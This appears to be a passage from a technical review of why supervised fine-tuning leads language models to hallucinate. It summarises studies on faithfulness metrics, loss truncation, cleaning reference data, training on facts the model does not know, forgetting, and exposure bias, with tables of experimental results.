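Maynez and colleagues tested how closely several automatic measures' rankings of summaries correlated with faithfulness, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The three versions of ROUGE had correlations between 0.16 and 0.20. A measure that compares a language model's word vectors, and so gives credit for synonyms, was no better at 0.19.

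Textual entailment was the best measure, at 0.43. It uses a classifier to estimate the probability that the summary follows from the article. It needs no reference, which probably explains much of its advantage. It was worse at predicting whether a summary was true (0.26), as expected, because it checks the summary only against the article.

Maynez and colleagues then used the entailment classifier to choose among the four systems' summaries of each article. The share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% for the best single system to 31.5%, while ROUGE fell. A developer who looked only at ROUGE would have rejected the improvement. But a system can score well on entailment by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails, and they recommend using entailment alongside a measure that uses the reference.

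### Dropping the references with the highest loss

Kang and Hashimoto looked for a way to ignore bad references without checking any facts. They read 300 Gigaword headlines and found that 35% included facts missing from the article text. An ordinary model's average loss was 34.3 on these headlines and 20.5 on the others, and over 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained such facts. A high loss therefore seemed to be a usable sign of unsupported content.

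Their method, loss truncation, works as follows:

1. Train on all the examples with the ordinary loss for a while. Early losses are uninformative, and a headline with an unsupported fact can still teach the model to write fluently.
2. Record the losses on the last 10,000 examples and find the cutoff that a chosen share c of them exceed.
3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for any example above the cutoff, so that it has no effect on the model.

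They justify this using total variation distance, which measures how well the best possible judge could tell the model's text from human text. It is 0 if the judge can only guess and 1 if the judge is always right. Unlike the ordinary loss, it cannot grow without limit. Kang and Hashimoto prove that

(total variation distance)² ≤ ½ × KL(remaining references ‖ model) + 2c + c²

Suppose a model writes exactly as people do, except that it never produces the worst 10% of references. The KL divergence from the full set of references is infinite, although the total variation distance is only 0.1. With c = 0.1, the new bound on the total variation distance is about 0.46, which is loose but finite. The bound holds whichever references the developer drops, so it is not evidence that the references with the highest loss are the bad ones, a claim that depends on the 300 headlines.

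Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each headline was in the article. Headlines from the truncated model averaged 3.79, against 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search and 3.63 for the human headlines. But the truncated model also generated many headlines for each article, and the software picked one from the tenth with the lowest loss. Kang and Hashimoto did not report ratings for an ordinary model with this selection step, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from truncation.

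The method also discards a lot of good text. Kang and Hashimoto set c to 0.6 for Gigaword, so training discarded about 60 of every 100 headlines. If only 35 in 100 contained new facts, at least 25 of the discarded 60 were sound. They acknowledge that truncation biases the model towards headlines that are easy to predict. A correct headline with an unusual name or a surprising event is likely to be among the first discarded, which is a drawback when the task is to report news.

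Truncation uses the loss to find bad references, but the loss does not distinguish false details from unexpected words. In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) tested on five datasets whether the loss identifies unsupported references. They counted a reference as unsupported if it contained a name, number, date or medical condition missing from the source. Before fine-tuning, the losses on supported and unsupported references did not differ significantly. After one pass through the data, the unsupported ones had a higher average loss, but the two groups overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them.

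They tried three alternatives: calculating the cutoff only from the loss on names, numbers and similar items; deleting unsupported sentences from the references; and deleting whole examples. The table gives the percentage of outputs that still had an unsupported item.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Loss truncation | Truncation by names and numbers | Sentences deleted | Examples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
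| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 | 42.1 | 37.1 |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| ASSET (general sentences) | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 | 12.8 | 22.3 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 |
| XSum (BBC) | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 70.0 | 69.3 |

Loss truncation helped on every dataset, but by very different amounts, and no method was best on all of them. On the BBC articles, unsupported names and numbers had a lower average loss than supported ones (0.95 against 1.35), the opposite of what truncation relies on. Perhaps many of the journalists' additions were predictable, such as the current year or a politician's job title.

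Flores and Cohan deleted every BBC example that contained an unsupported item, almost half of the total, but such items still appeared in 69.3% of the model's summaries. This is weaker evidence against cleaning than it seems, because they started from a model already fine-tuned on the original BBC summaries, and cleaning the data at that point may have been too late to undo the effect of that training. Their measure also counts true additions and some harmless differences in naming, so it overstates the number of errors.

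### Checking references against their sources

A more direct approach is to check each reference against its source and remove unsupported statements. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues nearly isolated the effect of doing this. Two medical students working in hospitals marked the unsupported statements in 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients, and the researchers removed or replaced those statements. They then fine-tuned Llama 2, an open 70-billion-parameter model, once on the original summaries and once on the cleaned ones.

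On 20 new cases, the model trained on the originals made 2.60 unsupported statements per summary, and the one trained on the cleaned versions made 1.55. Both left out about the same number of key facts, so the second model did not improve simply by including less. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 20 cases and the results varied widely between them. Training on the cleaned versions also left more than half of the unsupported statements in the model's summaries.

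Most of what the students marked in the doctors' summaries was probably true. Doctors often know things about a patient that aren't in the section of the record the model is given. A summary that is good for the patient can therefore be a bad demonstration for the model. Giving the model a longer extract from the record might fix this without changing the summary.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with ClimateGPT, a model for questions about climate change. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and supplies them with the question. Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) found in *Listen to the Context* that the passages supported only 30% of the claims in the answers of its 7-billion-parameter version. In a subset of 2,368 demonstrations from the fine-tuning data, the passages supported only 43% of the claims. The people who wrote these demonstrations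 had cited web addresses, and a program later chose an extract from each page, so an answer could be faithful to the whole page and still go well beyond the extract.

Thulke and colleagues removed the non-experts' examples that came with passages, about 4% of the data, and retrained the model. The share of supported claims rose from 30% to 57%. On a second set of questions, about climate policy documents, it rose from 44% to 58%. A separate detector found no unsupported text in 34% of the new model's answers, up from 6%.

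These are large gains for such a small change, but removing unfaithful answers may not have been the only cause. The experiment also removed, at the same time, about 1,000 examples in which the answer was faithful to a text in the prompt and all the retrieved passages were irrelevant distractors. Such examples could teach a model to ignore retrieved passages.

The automatic check, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o split the answers into claims and judged each one, is also imperfect. When Thulke and colleagues compared this method with expert labels on other models' answers, it agreed with 93.7% of the "faithful" labels but only 29.5% of the "not faithful" ones. They suspect the expert labels were often wrong and call for a fuller human evaluation.

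Filtering whole examples also throws away information about where the errors are. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o mark the unsupported passages in summaries from four open models. They compared SFT on only the summaries with no marks against training that also lowered the probability p of each marked word, by adding −log(1 − p) to the loss. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the consistency score GPT-4o gave to dialogue summaries rose from 4.58 to 4.75. The improvement is small, and GPT-4o did both the marking and the scoring. They also did not compare against training on unfiltered data, so the experiment does not show how much the filtering itself helped.

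Developers can be less strict about the prompts than about the answers. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) deliberately adds errors to one or the other. When 40% of the training examples had wrong answers, a small Qwen2 model's score on questions about a passage fell from 68.0 to 49.7. When the same share had typing errors in the passage instead, it scored 69.6. However, the wrong answers were answers to other questions, chosen at random, so they were much cruder errors than an unsupported but plausible detail, such as a date.

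### What cleaning cannot repair

Cleaning the reference texts can keep the model from learning a bad habit from them, such as adding a date to every headline. It does not change how the loss weights the remaining errors, and the model may still misread the source.

Cleaning can also remove information that readers want. Many of the BBC journalists' additions were useful background, and Thulke and colleagues note that an unsupported detail such as a year may make an answer more helpful. They suggest searching for passages that support each claim and adding them to the prompt, so that developers could keep the demonstration.

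Checking reference texts against a source is also of limited use when the model will have no source to work from. Retraining made ClimateGPT better at using retrieved passages, but there is no sign that it made the model more reliable without them. With passages, the share of its claims supported by a collection of climate documents rose from 61% to 69%. Without passages, the share was 59% before retraining and 57% after.

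Even a true reference can encourage guessing if it states facts the model does not know. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by rewriting demonstrations to fit what the base model can recall. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), after the open model Mistral was fine-tuned on the openings of Wikipedia articles, 54.9% of the claims in the biographies it wrote were supported. Fine-tuning on its own biographies, filtered by a classifier that used its internal activity, raised this to 76.6%, even though that training text was less accurate than Wikipedia.

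## Demonstrations that state facts the model does not know

A demonstration can be true and well supported yet state a fact the model does not know. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Where is Benedict located?", with the answer "Hubbard County", which is in Minnesota. Before fine-tuning, the answers from Google's PaLM 2-S included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. Fine-tuning on this pair raises the probability of "Hubbard County", but it may also teach the model to answer such questions with a confident place name whether or not it knows the place.

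### How a correct answer could teach guessing

Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, set out this worry early on. Behaviour cloning means training a system to make expert demonstrations as probable as possible, so SFT is one form of it. Gao's point is that demonstrators often know things that the model does not. Someone who knows where Benedict is will answer without hedging, and the loss rewards the model for doing the same. Since the model lacks the fact, the best it can do is spread its probability over the places that seem plausible. If h stands for one possible value of the missing fact, then

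p(answer) = Σ p(answer | h) p(h), with the sum over all values of h

Sampling from the left-hand side is the same as drawing h from the model's own guesses and then answering as if the model had observed h. A model that assigns Texas a 30% probability will therefore place Benedict in Texas 30% of the time, with no sign of uncertainty. It assigns almost no probability to "I don't know" because the demonstrators had no reason to write it.

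In Gao's example, a person with more common sense than the model needs to ask fewer questions, so a model that copies the person's rate of asking will fill the gaps with guesses. Developers who try to put everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt are bound to leave something out, because people take so much for granted, and nothing in the output will show the omission. A model that knows more than its demonstrator instead learns to collect information it doesn't need, which Gao considers less dangerous.

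John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar case in a 2023 talk. As The Decoder reported it, Schulman described a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that reads answers off the graph. If the model is trained to name the genre of Star Wars and its graph contains "sci-fi", it learns to answer from the graph. But if it is trained to name the spin-off film about Han Solo and its graph does not contain "Solo", it learns to answer even when it lacks the fact. The people who write the demonstrations usually can't tell which facts the model knows. The same problem arises when another model writes the demonstrations, and Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to hallucinate more.

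Goldberg's main argument for reinforcement learning builds on this talk. The argument applies only to questions that the model must answer from memory, not to summarising a supplied text or writing a story. If the model doesn't know the answer in a demonstration, it may memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but not much use, since the aim was to teach it to answer other questions. Or it may generalise and learn to make things up. The trainer can't leave such questions out without knowing what the model knows.

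Goldberg writes that this argument "provably holds", but how often a model generalises instead of memorising has to be measured. Readers of the post objected that training all of a model's parameters might add the missing fact, as pretraining does, and that the SFT models in OpenAI's InstructGPT work had hallucinated less than the base models. The trainer can also learn more about what the model knows than the argument assumes, because anyone with access to the base model can ask it the questions before fine-tuning.

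### Training on known and unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues ran a closely controlled test of whether unknown facts in the training data do harm. They took short questions about people, places and works from a dataset built on Wikidata. They put each question to the base model with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples, and recorded the most probable answer and 16 sampled answers for each prompt. They used these 170 answers to assign the fact to one of four categories.

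| Category | Base model's answers | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always correct | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes correct | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers ever correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
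| Unknown | Never correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data. The model had to answer these from what it already knew, so they treated a drop in accuracy as a sign of hallucination.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, deleting the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, when the model could reproduce every training answer, the unknown examples had greatly reduced accuracy, and having more of them reduced it further.

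Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear fit:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

When half of the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about four points. Accuracy actually fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training. The fit accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. The fit alone can't fully separate the effect of learning unknown facts from that of training for longer, since both increase over a run. The deletion experiment can, because long training did little harm when the unknown examples were removed.

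Training on one category at a time shows where accuracy was lost. The last two columns give accuracy on facts that the base model always got right.

| Training examples | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, best stopping point | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
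| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The model did learn the new facts, but it then got almost half of its best-known facts wrong. The table also shows that filtering too strictly can remove the best training examples, which were those the base model only sometimes got right. Practice on these apparently helped it produce other facts it did not reliably know.

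Early stopping is an easy remedy, but Gekhman and colleagues point out that it may work less well when one model trains on many tasks with different best stopping points. They also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". With half of the examples relabelled, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, and correct ones from 43% to about 36%. After this change, training for longer did not reduce accuracy on the questions the model answered.

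The study used one model and answers of a few words, and sorting the facts took more than 15 million model runs. Sorting the claims in a paragraph of advice is harder, since one paragraph can contain dozens. Even so, Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3, Meta's open model family, took care to align their fine-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pretraining.

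### What the model falls back on

If SFT teaches guessing, the guesses should resemble the answers the model saw when it was out of its depth in training. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model. They reasoned that a model which cannot connect an unfamiliar question to its answer can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions get. The best it can do without using the question is the single distribution P that minimises the total loss on the unfamiliar examples:

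P = the distribution with the smallest Σ loss(P, answerᵢ), with the sum over unfamiliar examples i

With the likelihood loss, which is lowest when the model's frequencies match the demonstrators', P is simply the mix of answers in those examples.

The first test compared two models trained on different sets of multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters. In the second, the answers to familiar questions still used all four letters, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models tended to answer familiar test questions correctly. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread and the second's towards half B and half C.

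The second test used trivia questions with short written answers. A model trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, gave that reply more often as the questions became less familiar. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" examples, but they were assigned to questions regardless of familiarity. It learned to use the phrase, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. Developers who add refusals to the training data therefore have to match them to gaps in the model's knowledge, so they still face the problem of finding those gaps.

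These results are good evidence that models learn to guess on questions they could not have answered. They do not explain why PaLM 2-S got known facts wrong after long training. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that guessing was the cause here too, because the harm spread to types of question absent from the training data. For example, training on new facts about where places are could lead to errors about who founded something. But a model might also make such errors because learning the new facts had damaged its memory of the old ones.

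### Damage to facts the model knew

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue that learning new facts during fine-tuning damages a model's memory of facts it already knew. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model, on 8,000 facts it reliably knew and 8,000 it did not know. Then they tested it on other facts it had reliably known before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall.

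The simplest of several methods tried for preventing the loss was to update only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and freeze the rest of the network. The model forgot very little and still learned to answer questions in the right format, but it learned almost none of the new facts. This suits a developer who wants to teach a format and doesn't care about the facts in the demonstrations.

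For developers who do want the model to learn the facts, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself:

1. Fine-tune for one pass on known facts, so that the model learns the format.
2. Keep a frozen copy of this model, called the teacher.
3. Continue training on known and unknown facts with the loss

loss = −log p(reference) + λ × KL(teacher ‖ model)

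They averaged the KL term over the token positions of the training examples and set λ to 1. They also sharpened both distributions before comparing them. Without sharpening, the loss at one position is lowest when the model's probabilities are halfway between the teacher's and a distribution that puts all the probability on the reference token. If the teacher gave the correct new answer a probability of 0.02, its target is 0.51, which makes it the most probable answer, and the other candidates keep the relative proportions they had in the teacher. Ordinary SFT would keep pushing the new answer towards 1 and everything else towards 0.

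| Training | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | 95.8% | – |
| Standard SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Penalty on changes to the parameters | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Self-distillation reduced the drop from about 15 points to about 2, with hardly any effect on learning. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, although their drop under standard SFT was somewhat smaller. Limiting changes to the parameters helped much less than limiting changes to the output probabilities.

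The benefit is harder to judge on realistic data. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. Standard SFT ended 7.4 points below the peak on held-out facts, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation. But standard SFT had reached that peak after three passes, and it finished only 2.6 points below the base model, a difference of about six answers on the 229-question test. As in the earlier study, stopping sooner would have avoided the loss.

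### Why similar names interfere

To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues made up places and assigned them to real countries. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions and countries were of the same kind in both cases, and the model learned all of the new facts. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the model learned a million places with realistic names, but by 0 to 4 points when the places had random identifiers, however many facts they added.

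This is hard to explain by a simple shortage of space, since a million facts should take up about as much space under either kind of name. Kaplan and colleagues think it is also evidence against learned guessing, because both sets train the model to answer every question. They propose that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

Their explanation treats the model as a memory that links a vector for each subject, its key, to a vector for each answer. When the model learns that new subject j has answer a, the score of any answer y for an old subject h changes by approximately

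change = η × [u(y) · (u(a) − ū)] × [k(j) · k(h)]

Here η is the learning rate, k(j) and k(h) are the two keys, u(y) and u(a) are answer vectors, and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The first bracket depends on the answers and the second on how much the keys overlap. Suppose learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 1 relative to Italy's. If Milan's key overlaps Bergadena's by 0.7, Greece's score for Milan also rises by 0.7 relative to Italy's. If the overlap is 0.05, the rise is 0.05.

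One such push is unlikely to matter, because Italy starts with a large lead as the answer for Milan. But thousands of new facts push in different directions, and their typical sum grows even though many of the pushes cancel. Kaplan and colleagues measure this build-up as the number of new facts times the average squared overlap. The model forgets a fact when the sum exceeds the correct answer's lead, so facts with a small lead should be the most likely to be forgotten. Facts that the base model only sometimes got right fared worse, with accuracy falling from about 64% to 43%.

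Another experiment varied the overlap gradually by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like string with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, the model's vectors for the made-up places were compared with those for real cities on a similarity scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

| Made-up places (10,000 facts) | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on known facts |
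|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like strings | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The theory correctly predicts the order of the effects but not their sizes. By these similarities, 10,000 name-like facts have a build-up of about 10,000 × 0.71², or 5,000, and a million identifiers have about 200,000. The identifiers should do far more damage, yet they cause a drop of 4 points at most. Kaplan and colleagues present their account as qualitative, and the overlap that matters must be narrower than what this similarity measures.

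The experiment also rules out only the simple case in which a model learns to guess equally on every question. A model can easily tell "Loc_fcfb46ee" from "Milan", so it could learn to guess about identifiers without changing how it answers questions about cities. The guessing would be more likely to spread to Milan if the model were trained on a million places with names like "Bergadena".

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found signs of a problem somewhere between a learned bad habit and a loss of stored knowledge. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and taught a model the facts for 2,000 of them before fine-tuning. When all the fine-tuning examples about one attribute used people who were new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half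 for the people it had already learned about. Including some familiar people in those examples made the drop much smaller. The model also paid less attention to the person's name when it produced the answer, which makes sense if the name had stopped being useful for that type of question.

The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by about 17 to 19 points on similarly worded tasks and 6 to 7 on differently worded ones, and it made little difference whether the tasks had the same meaning. Dang and colleagues repaired much of the damage by putting a small batch of known facts at the end of training, which helped more than mixing the same facts in throughout. The repair extended to types of fact that the final batch didn't cover, which suggests that the model still had much of the information but had become worse at retrieving it. Kaplan and colleagues also say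 that fine-tuning may impair recall of a fact without erasing it.

### Rewriting demonstrations to fit the model

Gekhman and colleagues could delete a whole question if the model didn't know the answer. An ordinary demonstration mixes known and unknown facts, so Becker and colleagues edited the answers claim by claim. Their method, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

1. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits the demonstration into claims and marks those that depend on knowledge.
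2. It writes five questions about each of these claims, and the base model answers each question twice.
3. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.
4. GPT-5 mini removes the unknown claims and keeps the rest of the answer's content and style. If too little remains, it writes a refusal.

They applied this method to 3,467 demonstrations that volunteers wrote for the Open Assistant project, using Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters as the base model. About a fifth of the claims that depended on knowledge were unknown to the model. The rewriting removed these 8,199 claims and turned 302 answers into refusals.

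They then asked the fine-tuned models about 500 varied subjects (WildHalu) and asked them to write biographies of 500 people. An automatic system checked each claim against Google results or Wikipedia. The table compares Recall Rewrite with two other ways of fitting the data to the model. UNIT deletes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. Evidence Rewrite has the base model write its own answers and keeps the claims that Wikipedia supports.

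| Training data | WildHalu: refusals | Supported claims | Share supported | Biographies: refusals | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| UNIT | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

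Using the base model's answers without checking them, as an earlier method called FLAME does, brought no improvement over the original demonstrations.

Recall Rewrite made the fewest errors, but partly by answering less. The shares imply that the number of wrong claims fell by about 53% on WildHalu and 78% in the biographies, while correct claims fell by 24% and 49%. The model declined to write half of the biographies. A score that counts a refusal as fully correct rose from 34.1 to 76.4 on the biographies, but Becker and colleagues caution that this reflects a more conservative model, not better answers to the same questions. They found that almost all the refusals were about subjects on which the standard model invented facts, though some on WildHalu were about well-known subjects.

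UNIT arguably offers the better trade-off for someone who wants an answer. By the same calculation, it removed about a quarter of the wrong claims on WildHalu and a third in the biographies, but almost none of the correct ones. It also takes much less work, since it needs no probing questions.

All of these methods also changed things other than the share of known claims, so Becker and colleagues varied this share directly. They used the same prompts each time, with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. Of the claims that needed knowledge, they kept only known ones, equal numbers of known and unknown ones, or only unknown ones. They kept claims that needed no knowledge in every case.

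| Known share of claims | Claims per training answer | WildHalu: refusals | Supported claims | Share supported | Biographies: refusals | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 97 | 5,418 | 84.7% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 45 | 5,806 | 78.7% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 22 | 4,458 | 79.0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Training only on known claims clearly helped. But going from half known to none known made no difference to the share of supported claims, which doesn't look like the linear relationship Gekhman and colleagues found. The original demonstrations, in which about 79% of these claims were known, did slightly worse than the version with no known claims. That comparison is imprecise because the original data had more examples and lacked the 302 added refusals.

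The refusals in the training data may explain the pattern. All three models were trained on the same number of them, yet one refused to write 214 biographies and another refused only 4. When the model knows every claim in the other answers, the training data links refusal to missing knowledge. That link weakens when those answers also contain unknown claims, because the model is then trained on many examples of answering without the knowledge. This resembles the trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues, in which training on "I don't know" responses helped only if they were paired with unfamiliar questions.

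Caution also had drawbacks in other tests. In one, half of the questions asked about things with invented names. The model trained on rewritten answers refused 66.3% of these, compared with 43.9% for standard SFT, but a smaller share of its refusals were justified (71.4% against 79.0%). It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. Its average over four general tests, including coding and mathematics, was about a point lower than that of standard SFT.

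### Forgetting and guessing together

Learned guessing and damaged memory can both occur, because the two main studies of 2026 measured different errors. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the base model had reliably known, so an error meant that the fine-tuned model had lost the fact or could no longer retrieve it. Becker and colleagues counted every false claim in long answers, many about people the base model had probably never known much about. A model that retained everything from pretraining could still make errors of this second kind, such as giving a false birthplace for an obscure chemist.

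Some of the evidence fits only one of the explanations. Models have no old facts to preserve about things with made-up names, so better preservation can't explain why Recall Rewrite refused more of those questions. A general habit of answering doesn't explain why errors about real cities depended on how city-like the new names were. The results with rewritten demonstrations are harder to attribute to one explanation, because removing unknown facts removes both the pressure to guess and the new facts that interfere with old ones. Part of the gain may therefore come from less forgetting.

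The remedies are not interchangeable either. Self-distillation keeps the model close to a teacher that has learned to answer every question, so there is no obvious reason it would increase refusals. Rewriting the demonstrations doesn't help a developer who wants to teach the model new facts. Neither team tested the other's remedy, and it would be useful to measure how many false claims a self-distilled model makes about obscure people.

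Both explanations imply that giving facts more weight in the loss could backfire even when every reference is correct. Extra weight on "Hubbard County" would train the model more strongly to state something it doesn't know, and might damage its knowledge of other counties. A weighting scheme would have to account for whether the model knows a fact as well as whether the fact is important.

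## Errors that grow when the model continues its own text

A fine-tuned model will sometimes produce a wrong token, whatever the demonstrations contain. SFT trains it only to continue reference text, but when generating it must continue its own text, including any errors. This mismatch, called exposure bias, can turn one invented detail into several.

Suppose the system that wrote about "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had to produce a paragraph instead of a sentence. With those words in its context, the most probable next sentence may well be about UKIP's campaign to leave the European Union, and the one after that might mention the leader's years in the European Parliament. Each sentence plausibly follows the last, but the paragraph now describes Nigel Farage, who led UKIP at the time, instead of Zac Goldsmith. The demonstrations contain few examples of correcting such an error, since journalists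 rarely publish a wrong name and correct it in the next sentence.

### How fast errors could accumulate

The same problem arises in imitation learning, where a system learns a task from records of an expert performing it. A car that copies a human driver may drift slightly to one side, reach a part of the road where the driver never went, and steer badly because it has no examples from there.

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*:

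cost of the system ≤ cost of the expert + e × T²

Here T is the number of steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate e is the average probability that the system chooses differently from the expert in situations the expert reached. For e = 0.01 and T = 50, the extra cost is at most 25. If errors had no effect on later steps, it would be at most 0.01 × 50, or 0.5.

The figure of 25 describes an extreme case. Suppose a model gets the first token wrong half the time but makes no mistakes after a correct start. Its average error rate over 50 tokens is still 1%. If a wrong first token makes every later token wrong, the expected number of wrong tokens is 0.5 × 50, or 25. If the risk of a mistake is instead 1% at every token and the model still never recovers, the expected number is about 11. Ross and colleagues also describe an example in which a second mistake can undo the first,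 and their formula for it gives 9.4.

The bound is this high because it covers the case where the system never recovers from a mistake. If the expert could recover from any mistake at an extra cost of at most u, the total extra cost would be at most u × e × T, where e is the system's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. For u = 3, this limit is 1.5.

The bound also counts every departure from the expert as an error, even writing "fire" where the expert wrote "blaze". Language models differ from their references far more often than once in a hundred tokens, mostly in harmless ways, so the bound poorly predicts how fast invented facts accumulate.

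### When likelihood training avoids the growth

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that imitation with the log loss, which SFT uses, can avoid error that grows quadratically with the sequence length T. The older argument multiplies the error rate per step by T to bound the chance of any mistake in the sequence, then multiplies by T again to account for the damage a mistake can do. The paper bounds the chance of any mistake directly, without the first multiplication. The log loss suits this approach because it measures the probability of the whole text.

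For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

extra cost ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, N is the number of candidate models that training chooses from, and R is the largest possible total cost of a text. T does not appear in the bound. If each text either passes or fails, R is 1 and the bound is the same for long and short texts. If every token can cost 1, R equals T, so the bound grows in proportion to T rather than to its square.

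The result depends on three conditions:

- One of the candidate models must match the expert exactly.
- The model should share its parameters across steps, as transformers do. Otherwise log N itself tends to grow with T.
- The expert must be consistent. Human writers are not, since some write "blaze" and others "fire". For varied experts, the extra cost falls more slowly as demonstrations are added, and if every token can cost 1, the number needed can grow with T² again.

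The first condition is doubtful for language models because their capacity is limited. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when this condition fails, next-token training may choose a model whose squared distance from the expert is greater than that of the closest available model by a factor proportional to the length of the text, even if that closest model is near the expert. In the worst case, this happens with any loss that adds up separate scores for each token.

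Foster and colleagues found that errors grew somewhat with sequence length in their language experiment, in which a transformer had to close a series of brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex model. The theory therefore allows anything from no growth in errors to a great deal, depending on how well the model can represent human writing.

### Measurements in language models

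An early experiment in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found only a small effect. The researchers gave a transformer trained on Wikipedia the opening of an article, followed by up to 60 tokens from either the real article or the model itself. The model then wrote 20 more tokens, which people rated out of 5. With 60 tokens of earlier text, quality averaged 3.61 after human text and 3.59 after the model's own, while consistency with the context averaged 3.93 and 3.80. Neither gap clearly grew with the length of the earlier text. Even when the researchers shuffled the words of the earlier text, the damage faded as the model kept writing.

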